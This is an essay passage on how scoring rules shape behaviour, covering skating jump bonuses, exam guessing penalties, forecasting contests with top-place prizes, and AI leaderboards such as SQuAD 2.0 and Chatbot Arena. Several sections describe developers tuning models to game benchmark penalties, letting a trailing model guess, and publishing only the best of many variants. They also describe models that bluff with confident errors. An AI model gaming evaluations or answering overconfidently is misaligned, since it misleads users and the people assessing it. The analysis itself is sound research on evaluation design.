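Jumps are harder when skaters are tired, so the ISU added 10% to the base value of jumps in the second half of a programme. In 2017–18 a triple Lutz was worth 6.0 points in the first half and 6.6 in the second. A fall on it lowered the score by 3.1 points, including the deduction. Moving the jump to the second half therefore raised the expected score unless tiredness lowered the chance of landing it by more than 0.6/3.1, or about 19 percentage points.

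This bonus was generous for well-trained skaters, and many took advantage of it. At the 2018 Olympics, by Hersh's count, nine of the top ten men put five of their eight free-skate jumping passes in the second half. Alina Zagitova, a 15-year-old Russian, put all her jumping passes in the second half of each programme, seven in the free skate and three in the short programme.

Zagitova beat Evgenia Medvedeva to the gold medal by 1.31 points. Medvedeva also put all three of her short-programme passes in the bonus period, but only five of her seven free-skate passes. Moving the other two to the second half would typically have added one or two points, depending on the jumps, so the bonus may have decided the title. At that season's Russian championships, three of the top ten women put all seven free-skate passes in the second half.

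The ISU capped the bonus from 2018–19 because it wanted more balanced programmes. Only the last jumping pass in the short programme and the last three in the free skate now qualify. Hersh reports that coaches had expected a milder cap of two and four passes, and that some had already paid for choreography based on it. Skaters could still put every jump in the second half, but the first four passes of a free skate would no longer earn the bonus.

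Liu and Shen record one later change to the marking, in 2022–23, when the ISU cut the number of marks for broader artistic and skating qualities from five to three. The cap and the wider range of grades were still in force in 2025–26.

At the Grand Prix Final in December 2025, the American skater Ilia Malinin landed seven clean quadruples in his free skate, one in each jumping pass, and set a record score of 238.24. The programme made full use of the 2018 limits. Malinin repeated only one type of quadruple, the Lutz. Golden Skate's *USA's Ilia Malinin lands record seven quads at Grand Prix Final* reports that he performed three of the seven after the halfway point, the most that could earn the bonus.

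## Penalties for wrong answers in exams

For decades, exam boards have deducted points for wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues cite such exams as a precedent for their proposal. Several well-known exams have dropped the deduction, partly for reasons that do not apply to AI. The deductions were much smaller than the penalties now proposed for benchmarks.

### The correction for guessing

On a multiple-choice question with k options, someone who knows nothing will pick the right one about once in k tries. The classic correction, which examiners call formula scoring, takes this gain away:

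**score = R − W/(k − 1),**

where R is the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Blanks earn nothing. Frary's *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (1988), a teaching text for people who design tests, gives the example of a candidate who gets 25 questions right and 12 wrong on a test with five options per question. The score is 25 − 12/4, or 22.

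A blind guess earns one point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) with probability (k − 1)/k, so on average it earns

1/k − (k − 1)/k × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0.

The error penalty L is therefore 1/(k − 1), so the break-even probability L/(1 + L) is 1/k, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right.

| Test | Error penalty L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exam with five options | 1/4 | 20% |
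| Exam with four options | 1/3 | 25% |
| True-or-false exam | 1 | 50% |
| AI benchmark, L = 1 | 1 | 50% |
| AI benchmark, L = 3 | 3 | 75% |
| AI benchmark, L = 9 | 9 | 90% |

Under the classic correction, a candidate who is 40% sure of an answer on a five-option exam should give it, whereas a model that is 40% sure should abstain under even the mildest of the three AI penalties. The classic correction would have almost no effect on questions without listed options. For a question about someone's birthday, which has 365 possible answers, it would deduct 1/364 of a point per error. The AI proposal instead bases the penalty on the harm an error does.

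Under formula scoring, a candidate who wants the highest average score never does better by leaving a question blank, as Budescu and Bar-Hillel pointed out in *To Guess or Not to Guess*. With partial knowledge, guessing raises the average score. In another of Frary's examples, a candidate can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. That produces about 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 1⅔ points.

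Early instructions nevertheless told candidates not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected that candidates who ignored this advice would tend to outscore equally able ones who followed it. Most later instructions encouraged candidates to guess once they could rule out an option.

### Does the penalty make scores more accurate?

Lucky guesses add noise to exam scores. Someone who guesses blindly on 20 four-option questions will get between three and seven right about four times in five, so two equally ignorant candidates can easily finish several points apart. Deducting a third of a point per error brings the average score from blind guessing down to zero but doesn't remove the luck. The penalty reduces noise only if it leads people to leave blanks. Frary explains that if everyone answers every question, scoring with or without the penalty ranks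 the candidates in the same order.

The benefit therefore depends on which questions candidates skip. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, rejected the old assumption that candidates either know an answer or guess at random. He still found formula scoring clearly superior, but his argument, as Frary describes it, assumes that candidates skip only questions on which they would otherwise have guessed at random.

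Researchers tested this by having people go back and answer the questions they had skipped. Cross and Frary found in 1977 that these answers were right more often than chance, so the candidates had lost points by skipping. Angoff and Schrader's larger study in 1984 found no reason to believe that such answers beat chance, but a reanalysis of their data found that they did in one phase of the study. Frary concluded in 1988 that the benefits and harms of formula scoring were generally minimal.

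Harsher penalties might have more effect. In *Hit or miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna modelled answers to Turkey's university entrance exam, which had five options per question and deducted a quarter of a point per error. They had no record of individual answers, so they inferred skipping from the pattern of total scores. On a 45-question test, for example, candidates who answer everything can score only 45, 43.75, 42.5 and so on, in steps of 1.25. A cluster of candidates at those scores suggests that many of them answered every question.

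In their simulations, raising the penalty from 0.25 to 1 improved the exam's precision about as much as lengthening it from 45 to 70 questions, according to their summary on VoxEU. A penalty of 1 is the lowest of the three proposed for AI. The result depends on students responding to the harsher rule as the model predicts, and no exam board has tested that penalty on these students.

Another simulation, in the Paris School of Economics paper *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, found that formula scoring and counting right answers measured ability with similar errors. With either method, an examiner would need about 30% more questions, on average, to match the accuracy of a rule that set the mark for a blank efficiently. Adding a deduction therefore does not guarantee a more precise test, and the size of the deduction matters.

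### Equal knowledge, unequal scores

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. Two candidates each face ten five-option questions on which their best answer has a 40% chance of being right. One answers all ten and gains 10 × (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25), or 2.5 points on average. The other leaves them blank and gains nothing. They know the same amount, so the difference comes only from their willingness to guess.

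Katherine Baldiga studied penalties for wrong answers in a laboratory experiment published in 2014, using practice questions from SAT subject tests. When there was no penalty, everyone answered every question. When Baldiga introduced a small penalty and presented the task as an SAT, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew the material equally well. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped more scored lower. Women's greater reluctance to take risks explained part of the difference in skipping.

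In a much larger experiment, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019) analysed 9,906 tests from three years of a school maths contest in Madrid (*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*). A right answer earned five points and a wrong one nothing. A blank earned nothing in the first 13 questions and one point in the last 12. The last 12 questions gave the same incentives as a quarter-point penalty on one-point questions, since subtracting one point from each outcome leaves 4 for a right answer, 0 for a blank and −1 for a wrong one.

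Girls left more blanks than boys even in the first part, where a blank could not help their score. The gap almost doubled in the second part, from 0.17 to 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much participants typically vary). This increase moved girls down about ten places in a ranking of roughly a thousand, on top of the 51 by which they already trailed. Because the same pupils took both parts, differences in ability cannot easily explain the change. In earlier contests, which used the same scoring rule throughout, boys and girls did not respond differently to the two halves.

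The extra gap was concentrated among the strongest pupils. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found no significant difference among the weaker ones. A survey suggested that risk aversion was the main cause, ahead of confidence.

Until the 2015 admissions round, Chile's national university entrance exam deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman and Klinowski (2020) compared results before and after Chile removed the penalty. (Coffman previously published as Baldiga.) Women had skipped considerably more questions than men, and that gap shrank after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among high scorers and in maths, social science and chemistry.

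The new rule applied to every Chilean candidate, so there was no ordinary control group. However, men and women took the same exams, so comparing them removes the effect of an easier or harder exam, unless the new exams suited one sex better.

Other studies found that penalties did little or no harm to women. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried penalties in a final exam for more than 500 economics students in Spain. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those with penalties. Stronger students gained from the penalties, and in this class they were more likely to be women.

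Akyol and colleagues estimated that in Turkey, high-scoring men answered a question when they were at least 26% sure, and high-scoring women when they were at least 27% sure. This difference matters only when a student's confidence in the best option falls between those two figures, and answering then gains 0.08 points on average. They concluded that differences in risk attitude had a negligible effect on who reached the top score groups.

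Risk attitude may also be too simple an explanation. Saygin and Atwater also used Turkish admissions data in *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, and found that women skipped significantly more questions than men only in the quantitative track. Within that track, the gap was larger in maths and reversed in literature. A general dislike of risk should affect every subject in the same direction, so confidence in the subject probably matters too.

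There is strong evidence that people with equal knowledge skip questions at different rates, but the effect on their scores varies a good deal between exams. Most of the research compares men and women because exam records include sex, but any cautious candidate can lose points by skipping questions.

### Why exam boards dropped the penalty

The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university admissions test, announced in 2014 that it would stop deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer. The change took effect in March 2016. Education Week (2014) reported that the stated aim was to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies". Inside Higher Ed described students playing "strategy games" over how many options they had to eliminate before a guess was worthwhile.

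The best strategy was simple, since any hint of knowledge made a guess worth taking. But candidates had to know this, so their marks could depend partly on how well they had been coached. The usual coaching advice was to guess only after ruling out an option. Akyol and colleagues consider that advice unhelpful, because a student may find all five options plausible and still have a favourite with a 30% chance of being right.

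The College Board also had commercial reasons to simplify the test. The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT* presented the redesign as a move towards the ACT, the SAT's main rival, which did not penalise wrong answers. The redesign also cut the answer options per question from five to four and changed much of the content, so comparing SAT scores from before and after 2016 cannot isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

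The College Board had already made the same change in May 2011 to its Advanced Placement exams, which can earn school pupils university credit. A notice that Diamond Bar High School passed on to families said that research had found both scoring methods valid. It linked the change to the programme's growth, which required more versions of each exam, rather than to any failure of the penalties.

Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, called formula scoring irrational and argued that counting right answers was superior. Frary, a more moderate critic, thought deducting marks for wrong answers was worth considering for very difficult tests with low pass marks, where many candidates have no basis for answering many of the questions. Spain's exam for doctors entering specialist training still scored errors and blanks differently when Iriberri and Rey-Biel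 wrote in 2019.

### Marking confidence as well as answers

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a scheme in which candidates answer every question and choose one of three confidence levels for each answer. Higher levels raise both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

| Confidence level | Right | Wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
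|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The thresholds come from comparing neighbouring levels. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average at level 2 and p at level 1, and the two are equal at p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 are equal at p = 0.8. A student therefore scores lower on average by choosing a low level when 90% sure or a high level when 50% sure. Nobody gains by leaving a blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no points.

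Medical students at University College London used the scheme from the 1990s, at first mainly to test themselves. Gardner-Medwin reported that, with practice, they chose confidence levels sensibly, and that confidence-based marks ranked them more reliably than the number of right answers on the same exams. These results came from the scheme's inventor and from students who had used it before. Few large public exams have adopted anything similar. Akyol and colleagues note that methods that ask candidates to reveal their beliefs are often hard to use well.

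Asking test-takers how confident they are can also change which group scores higher. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites a study in which male first-year students did significantly better than female students on SAT questions with no penalty for wrong answers. When students also rated their confidence, the difference was no longer significant. Petrova's *Women score higher than men on fluid intelligence tests* (2026) describes newer research in which women outscored men when test-takers could spread their answer across several options and earned money for doing it well.

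### Which objections apply to AI

Penalties for wrong answers are unfair to cautious students, because an exam is supposed to measure what they know and they cannot easily become less cautious for it. This problem mostly disappears with AI, because a developer can adjust how readily a model answers by training it further or setting a confidence threshold. Users also care how readily a model answers, so a benchmark can reasonably measure it.

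The score would still mix a model's knowledge with its tendency to answer. If two models have the same knowledge but only one has been tuned for the benchmark's penalty, that one will rank higher. Organisers can show this by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions next to the score.

Strategic coaching carries over almost completely from exams to AI benchmarks, because a developer can tune a model to a known penalty far more precisely than a tutor can train a student. Learning when to guess largely distracts students from the subject, but it is what the penalty is meant to teach a model. Coaching a model is therefore harmful only if it keeps bluffing elsewhere, which is the risk with open rubrics.

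The main argument for exam penalties, that they reduce noise from lucky guesses, is weak for large AI benchmarks. A model that guessed blindly on all 14,042 four-option questions in MMLU would score about 25%, and luck would typically change that score by less than half a percentage point. Luck is a real problem in much shorter tests, such as a 45-question exam. The case for penalising models therefore has to rest on the harm that confident errors do to users.

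Exam research also gives little reassurance about the much larger penalties proposed for AI. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering with probability p of being right earns (1 + L)(p − t) points on average, where t is the break-even probability. A candidate who answers when p is ten percentage points below t loses an average of 0.125 points with a quarter-point penalty, while a model that makes the same mistake with a penalty of 9 loses a full point. The Turkish finding that attitudes to risk hardly mattered came from an exam where such mistakes lost few points. Exam candidates also often skipped questions they should have answered, whereas the four models in the SimpleQA experiment answered too many when the penalty was 3 or 9.

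Even a perfectly calibrated candidate may guess when guessing lowers their expected score. Akyol and colleagues suggest that weaker students in Turkey may have welcomed risk because their expected score would not have won them a university place. A developer whose model is likely to come second on a leaderboard may have a similar reason to let it guess.

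## Forecasting contests in which only the top places win

Forecasting contests show more clearly than exams how people may sacrifice expected points to try to finish near the top. Entrants give probabilities for future events, such as a team winning its next game, and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The usual scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but a prize for the highest-ranked entrants can remove the incentive to report them.

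### A score that rewards honesty

Many contests use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

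p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = **p(1 − p) + (q − p)²**,

a formula that Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, uses to compare forecasters. The forecaster has no influence over the first term, and the second is smallest when q = p. With a true probability of 70%, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21 and saying 90% gives 0.25. A rule under which forecasters get their best average score only by stating what they believe is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

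An error penalty on a benchmark is a cruder version of this. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a model's choice to answer or abstain shows at most whether its confidence is above or below 75%.

### Why a prize for first place changes the answer

Suppose only the forecaster with the better score wins anything. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance and her rival thinks 90%. If both are honest, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she says 95%, she wins whenever it happens. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but her chance of the prize rises from 20% to 80%.

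Most forecasters probably care about both accuracy and winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler modelled such forecasters in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007). They found that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate, reporting a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes. One reason is that exaggerating by one percentage point worsens the average Brier score by only 0.0001, so even a small improvement in the chance of winning can outweigh that loss.

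With more rivals, an honest forecaster can have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance of happening. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't.

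Random errors can also help an entrant win. Aldous considers 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages a slightly worse 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. In a large field, some of these less accurate entrants will probably beat the perfect forecaster by luck. Aldous simulated contests with 300 entrants whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate entrant never won. Accurate forecasters did better when Aldous made the whole field less accurate, because the best entrants' forecasts were then no longer almost identical.

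Exaggeration can help the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others that, under certain assumptions, a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than an average of honest ones. This result is of little use for AI benchmarks, because a customer uses one model at a time.

### A lottery that restores honest reports

Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest must involve some chance if every forecaster is always to have a strict incentive to be honest. They designed a lottery called ELF, in which each of n entrants starts with an equal chance of winning. The organiser then adjusts it according to the results:

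**chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average of the others' scores)/n.**

Here the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. An entrant cannot change the others' scores, so she can improve her chance of winning only by raising her own expected score, and she maximises that by reporting her forecast honestly. The idea of comparing each forecaster with the average of the rest comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*.

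In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning the lottery if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%, so exaggerating no longer improves her chance of winning.

The drawback is that the prize often goes to someone other than the best forecaster. In a contest with n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so with 100 entrants even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance. A second version runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the best forecaster almost certainly wins.

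The number of events needed can be very large. For 100 forecasters, Frongillo and colleagues estimated that the original proof required on the order of a million events to guarantee a winner within 0.1 of the best forecaster on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. Their improved guarantee still requires about 440,000 events for 95% certainty. If everyone reported honestly regardless of the rules, choosing the highest score would require about 1,500. They also proposed a different lottery, in which an entrant's chance of winning depends smoothly on her total score. It needs far fewer events but keeps reports only approximately honest.

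Either lottery would be hard to use on an AI leaderboard. Developers and customers expect the model with the best score to come first, and a developer that lost the draw would have an obvious complaint.

### A model two points behind

The same problem can arise on a question-answering benchmark that penalises errors. Suppose a model has five questions left and is 2 points behind a rival that has already finished. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention earns 0. The model has a 40% chance of getting each question right. Guessing all five would lose 1 point on average, so abstaining gives the best expected score, but it also guarantees that the model finishes second.

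| Right answers out of five | Points gained | Probability | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 | 1.0% | 3 ahead |
| 4 | +3 | 7.7% | 1 ahead |
| 3 | +1 | 23.0% | 1 behind |
| 2 | −1 | 34.6% | 3 behind |
| 1 | −3 | 25.9% | 5 behind |
| 0 | −5 | 7.8% | 7 behind |

Guessing gives the model an 8.7% chance of overtaking its rival. If only first place matters, it should guess. In practice the model would not have access to the rankings, but its developer would, and could tune it to answer more readily.

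A leader has the opposite incentive, to play safe. If it is 2 points ahead with five questions left and a 60% chance on each, answering them all gains 1 point on average but loses the lead 8.7% of the time. Abstaining guarantees a win. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, found that this caution can persist however many events a contest has. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the others know nothing. With 32 or more events, when the true probability is 90%, she does better to forecast 70% than 90%, because a moderate forecast protects her large lead.

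The incentive for a trailing model to guess shrinks quickly as tests get longer. If the five-question example came at the end of a 100-question test, then on a 1,000-question test the same gap in ability would leave the model 20 points behind with 50 uncertain questions. Its chance of overtaking by guessing on all 50 would be about 5 in a million.

Guessing does not help much in a close race on a long test either. For example, a model might answer 1,400 questions with an 80% chance of getting each right, and have an expected total 2 points below a rival's published score. Luck will typically move its total by about 30 points in either direction, so it already has about a 47% chance of finishing ahead. If it also guesses on 50 questions with a 40% chance of success, its expected total falls by 10 points and its chance of finishing ahead falls to about 35%. The extra guesses add little to the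 variation in its total, so the expected loss of points matters more.

Monroe and colleagues proved a related result for two forecasters. If both have a realistic chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other's reports, they should report close to what they believe. The result may not hold in a larger field, where each forecaster has to beat the best of all the others. Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers could reduce the temptation to misreport by revealing less on the leaderboard during a contest.

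Gambling becomes attractive again on benchmarks with a few dozen tasks, where a few lucky guesses can close a large gap. It also becomes attractive when a developer can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result, much as developers have tested private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. If ten versions guessed independently on the five questions above, there would be a 60% chance that at least one overtook the rival, or 84% with 20 versions. The real chances would be lower because versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, but the developer would lose nothing from the failures.

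### Do entrants really exaggerate?

Some successful entrants have said they aimed for a prize rather than the best expected score. Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data-science contests, runs an annual competition to predict games in the American college basketball tournament. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. Landgraf modelled both the games and rivals' likely submissions, then searched for the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five, which earned prizes.

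Landgraf estimated that honest forecasts would have had a 15% chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25% for the optimised ones, according to interview extracts in the blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017). The 25% was for two entries, which the contest allowed, so some of the gain may have come from the second entry. Both figures depend on Landgraf's own model of the contest.

In another contest, 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions about 2022. It used a logarithmic score, which is also proper. According to the entry form, there was no strategic advantage in being dishonest, but the winner, Ryan Kupyn, disagreed. Astral Codex Ten's *who predicted 2022* (2023) reports that Kupyn thought other entrants were underestimating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. He therefore gave higher probabilities on related questions, such as those on inflation, than he would have given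 each one alone. He explained that "last place was no worse than second", and that he would probably have done much worse than average without the invasion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, said he had been deliberately overconfident and had accepted a slightly worse expected score.

These accounts show that some entrants exaggerate their forecasts, but not how many. They come from entrants who did well, and interviewers would have had less reason to talk to anyone who took similar risks and failed.

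The M6 investment challenge provides data on unsuccessful entrants too. Over a year, 163 teams chose portfolios from 100 assets, and organisers ranked them by return adjusted for risk. About 75% of the average team's positions were bets that prices would rise. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, divided the teams by how heavily they relied on such bets. Of the teams that relied on them less, 10.8% finished in the final top ten, compared with 1.3% of the others. These contrarian teams were also overrepresented at the bottom, as one would expect if they were taking more risk relative to the field.

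Staněk also simulated a team that chose its portfolios purely to come first. The team bet against the crowd more heavily when it was behind. It had a 1.9% chance of winning, about three times a typical team's, despite worse expected performance. The real teams may have had other motives, and some may simply have expected prices to fall. They were also choosing investments rather than stating probabilities.

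Exaggeration is not always the best way to stand out. Before Kaggle's 2016 basketball contest, adamwlev simulated 900 entrants who all knew the true odds (*To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*). When they exaggerated by different amounts, the five who exaggerated least won about half the prize money. When they instead added different amounts of random noise, none of the 88 most accurate entrants won anything. Another simulation suggested that exaggeration might help entrants with less accurate models, but adamwlev thought that simulation needed more runs.

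None of this evidence directly measures how far entrants' forecasts differ from their beliefs. An organiser could test for a difference by randomly assigning entrants to be paid either according to their scores or only for finishing near the top. If the second group gave more extreme probabilities on the same questions, the prize structure would be the likely cause.

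## Earlier scoring changes on AI leaderboards: SQuAD 2.0 and Chatbot Arena

Two leading AI leaderboards changed what they rewarded before Kalai and colleagues made their proposal. In 2018, SQuAD, once the dominant reading test for AI systems, added questions with no answer, so systems had to learn to abstain. In 2024, Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, began correcting its ranking for the length and formatting of answers.

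### A reading test with unanswerable questions

In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a system has to pick out the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a given question. In the first version, every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing the phrase that looked most relevant, without checking that it answered the question.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. The crowdworkers who wrote them made sure each paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. It doesn't answer the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", but a system that doesn't check whether the answer is there may give the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

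In the new version, SQuAD 2.0, about half the test questions had no answer. A system earned a full point for abstaining on one of these and nothing for any other response. The researchers made SQuAD 2.0 the main benchmark on the official leaderboard.

The best system tested had an F1 score of 85.8 out of 100 on the old version of SQuAD, 5.4 points below people. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Retrained for SQuAD 2.0, the system scored 66.3, which was 23.2 points below people. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9.

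SQuAD 2.0's new rule rewarded systems for abstaining when a question had no answer, but not when it had one they didn't know. Abstaining on an answerable question earned zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the rule was not an error penalty. Suppose a system thinks there is a 30% chance that a question is unanswerable and a 40% chance that its best guess is right. Guessing earns 0.4 points on average and abstaining earns 0.3, so the system should guess, even though it will probably be wrong. If it is certain that the paragraph contains an answer, it should guess however unsure it is of what the answer is.

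### Ten months to pass the human score

The first systems estimated the probability of each possible answer and the probability that the question was unanswerable. They abstained when the second probability exceeded a threshold. Rajpurkar and colleagues tuned this threshold for each system on a separate set of questions to maximise its score. This worked slightly better than choosing the most probable response, possibly because half the test questions were unanswerable, compared with a third of the training questions. The tuning may therefore have partly fitted each system to the test's mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

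The table shows the best F1 score listed on Stanford's leaderboard at five dates. The human score is 89.45.

| Date | System | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2018 | Best system at launch | 66.3 |
| 13 September 2018 | Microsoft's nlnet | 77.1 |
| 8 November 2018 | Google's BERT | 83.1 |
| 20 March 2019 | A combination of models based on BERT | 89.47 |
| 4 June 2021 | Ricoh's IE-Net | 93.2 |

Part of the rise in SQuAD 2.0 scores came from better reading in general. BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, also did better on the old version of SQuAD, which can serve as a rough control. When SQuAD 2.0 launched, the best system scored 19.5 points lower on it than on the old version. The gap was 8.8 points for BERT, and by 2021 the top scores on the two versions were only 2.5 points apart. The test sets were not identical, but such a large drop in the gap suggests that systems also got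 much better at handling unanswerable questions.

A change to one influential benchmark was enough to make many teams build systems that could decline to answer. More than a dozen entries on the SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard have "verifier" in their names, which refers to a component that checks whether the paragraph supports a proposed answer.

### Did abstention carry over to other questions?

Jia and Liang, who helped create SQuAD 2.0, later worked with Kamath to test whether training on it helped a system avoid mistakes elsewhere (*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, 2020). They started with a version of BERT trained on the original SQuAD and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as trivia or news. Every question had an answer, so the system needed to abstain only when it would otherwise be wrong.

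The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When it gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. By abstaining when its confidence was low, it could answer 48% of all the questions and get 80% of those right. If it had abstained only on questions it would have got wrong, it could have answered 75% at the same accuracy.

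Training on SQuAD 2.0 instead of the original SQuAD made almost no difference. Kamath and colleagues combined the error rates at all confidence thresholds into one figure, where lower is better. The system scored 20.8 when trained on SQuAD 2.0 and 20.5 when trained on the original. A separate program that learned to predict the system's mistakes worked better. Trained on a mixture of SQuAD and a third dataset, it raised the share of questions answered from 48% to 56%.

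Methods that predicted the system's mistakes also did poorly in the reverse test, giving the correct response on only 53–54% of SQuAD 2.0 questions, while always abstaining would have scored 49%. Kamath and colleagues concluded that recognising an unanswerable question is a very different task from knowing when one is likely to be wrong. The benchmark had rewarded only the first task, and that was what developers had learned to do.

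That experiment used a small model from 2018, but much larger models still struggled to abstain in 2025. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included false premises, missing details and questions with unknown answers. Making models larger helped little. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, the subjects this training covers. This may be because such training usually rewards a correct final answer but gives no reward for declining to answer.

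*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. If this is common, better scoring could help, because rewards can change whether a model acts on what it recognises. Both studies date from mid-2025, and newer models may do better.

### How Chatbot Arena corrects for style

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and the site then reveals the models' names (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

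The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for head-to-head contests. The gap between two AI models' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, introduced "style control" to remove this effect. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which adds the difference in style to the calculation:

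**log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference.**

The log-odds is the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. For length, the style difference is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

rescaled so that different features are comparable. Dividing by the total length makes a gap of 20 words count for more between short answers. The result is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 words, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. The calculation has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, and it estimates every γ from the votes.

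Length had the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the other three features. If two models are equally strong and their answers differ only in length, an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time.

The correction changed many ranks. The table also shows the results for hard prompts, which LMSYS ranked separately. Models can share a rank.

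| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Style control removes the reward for longer answers without penalising them. Longer answers still win more votes, but the calculation adjusts for the usual effect of length. Lengthening a model's answers therefore improves its adjusted ranking only if the extra text wins more votes than extra text usually does.

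LMSYS acknowledged that the method could also remove credit for real quality, since a longer answer may win because it explains more. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) provide some evidence on this in *What Wins a Vote?*, which analyses about 137,000 votes on 116 models from a French government-backed site that works like Chatbot Arena. Correcting for formatting changed the ranking and slightly weakened its agreement with all seven benchmarks of ability they used, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. None of the differences in agreement was statistically clear, and they could not show that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability.

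### Did developers change their models' style?

No one seems to have studied whether commercial developers made their models' answers shorter or less formatted because of style control. A useful study would compare how successive models from each developer, released before and after the change, answer the same prompts.

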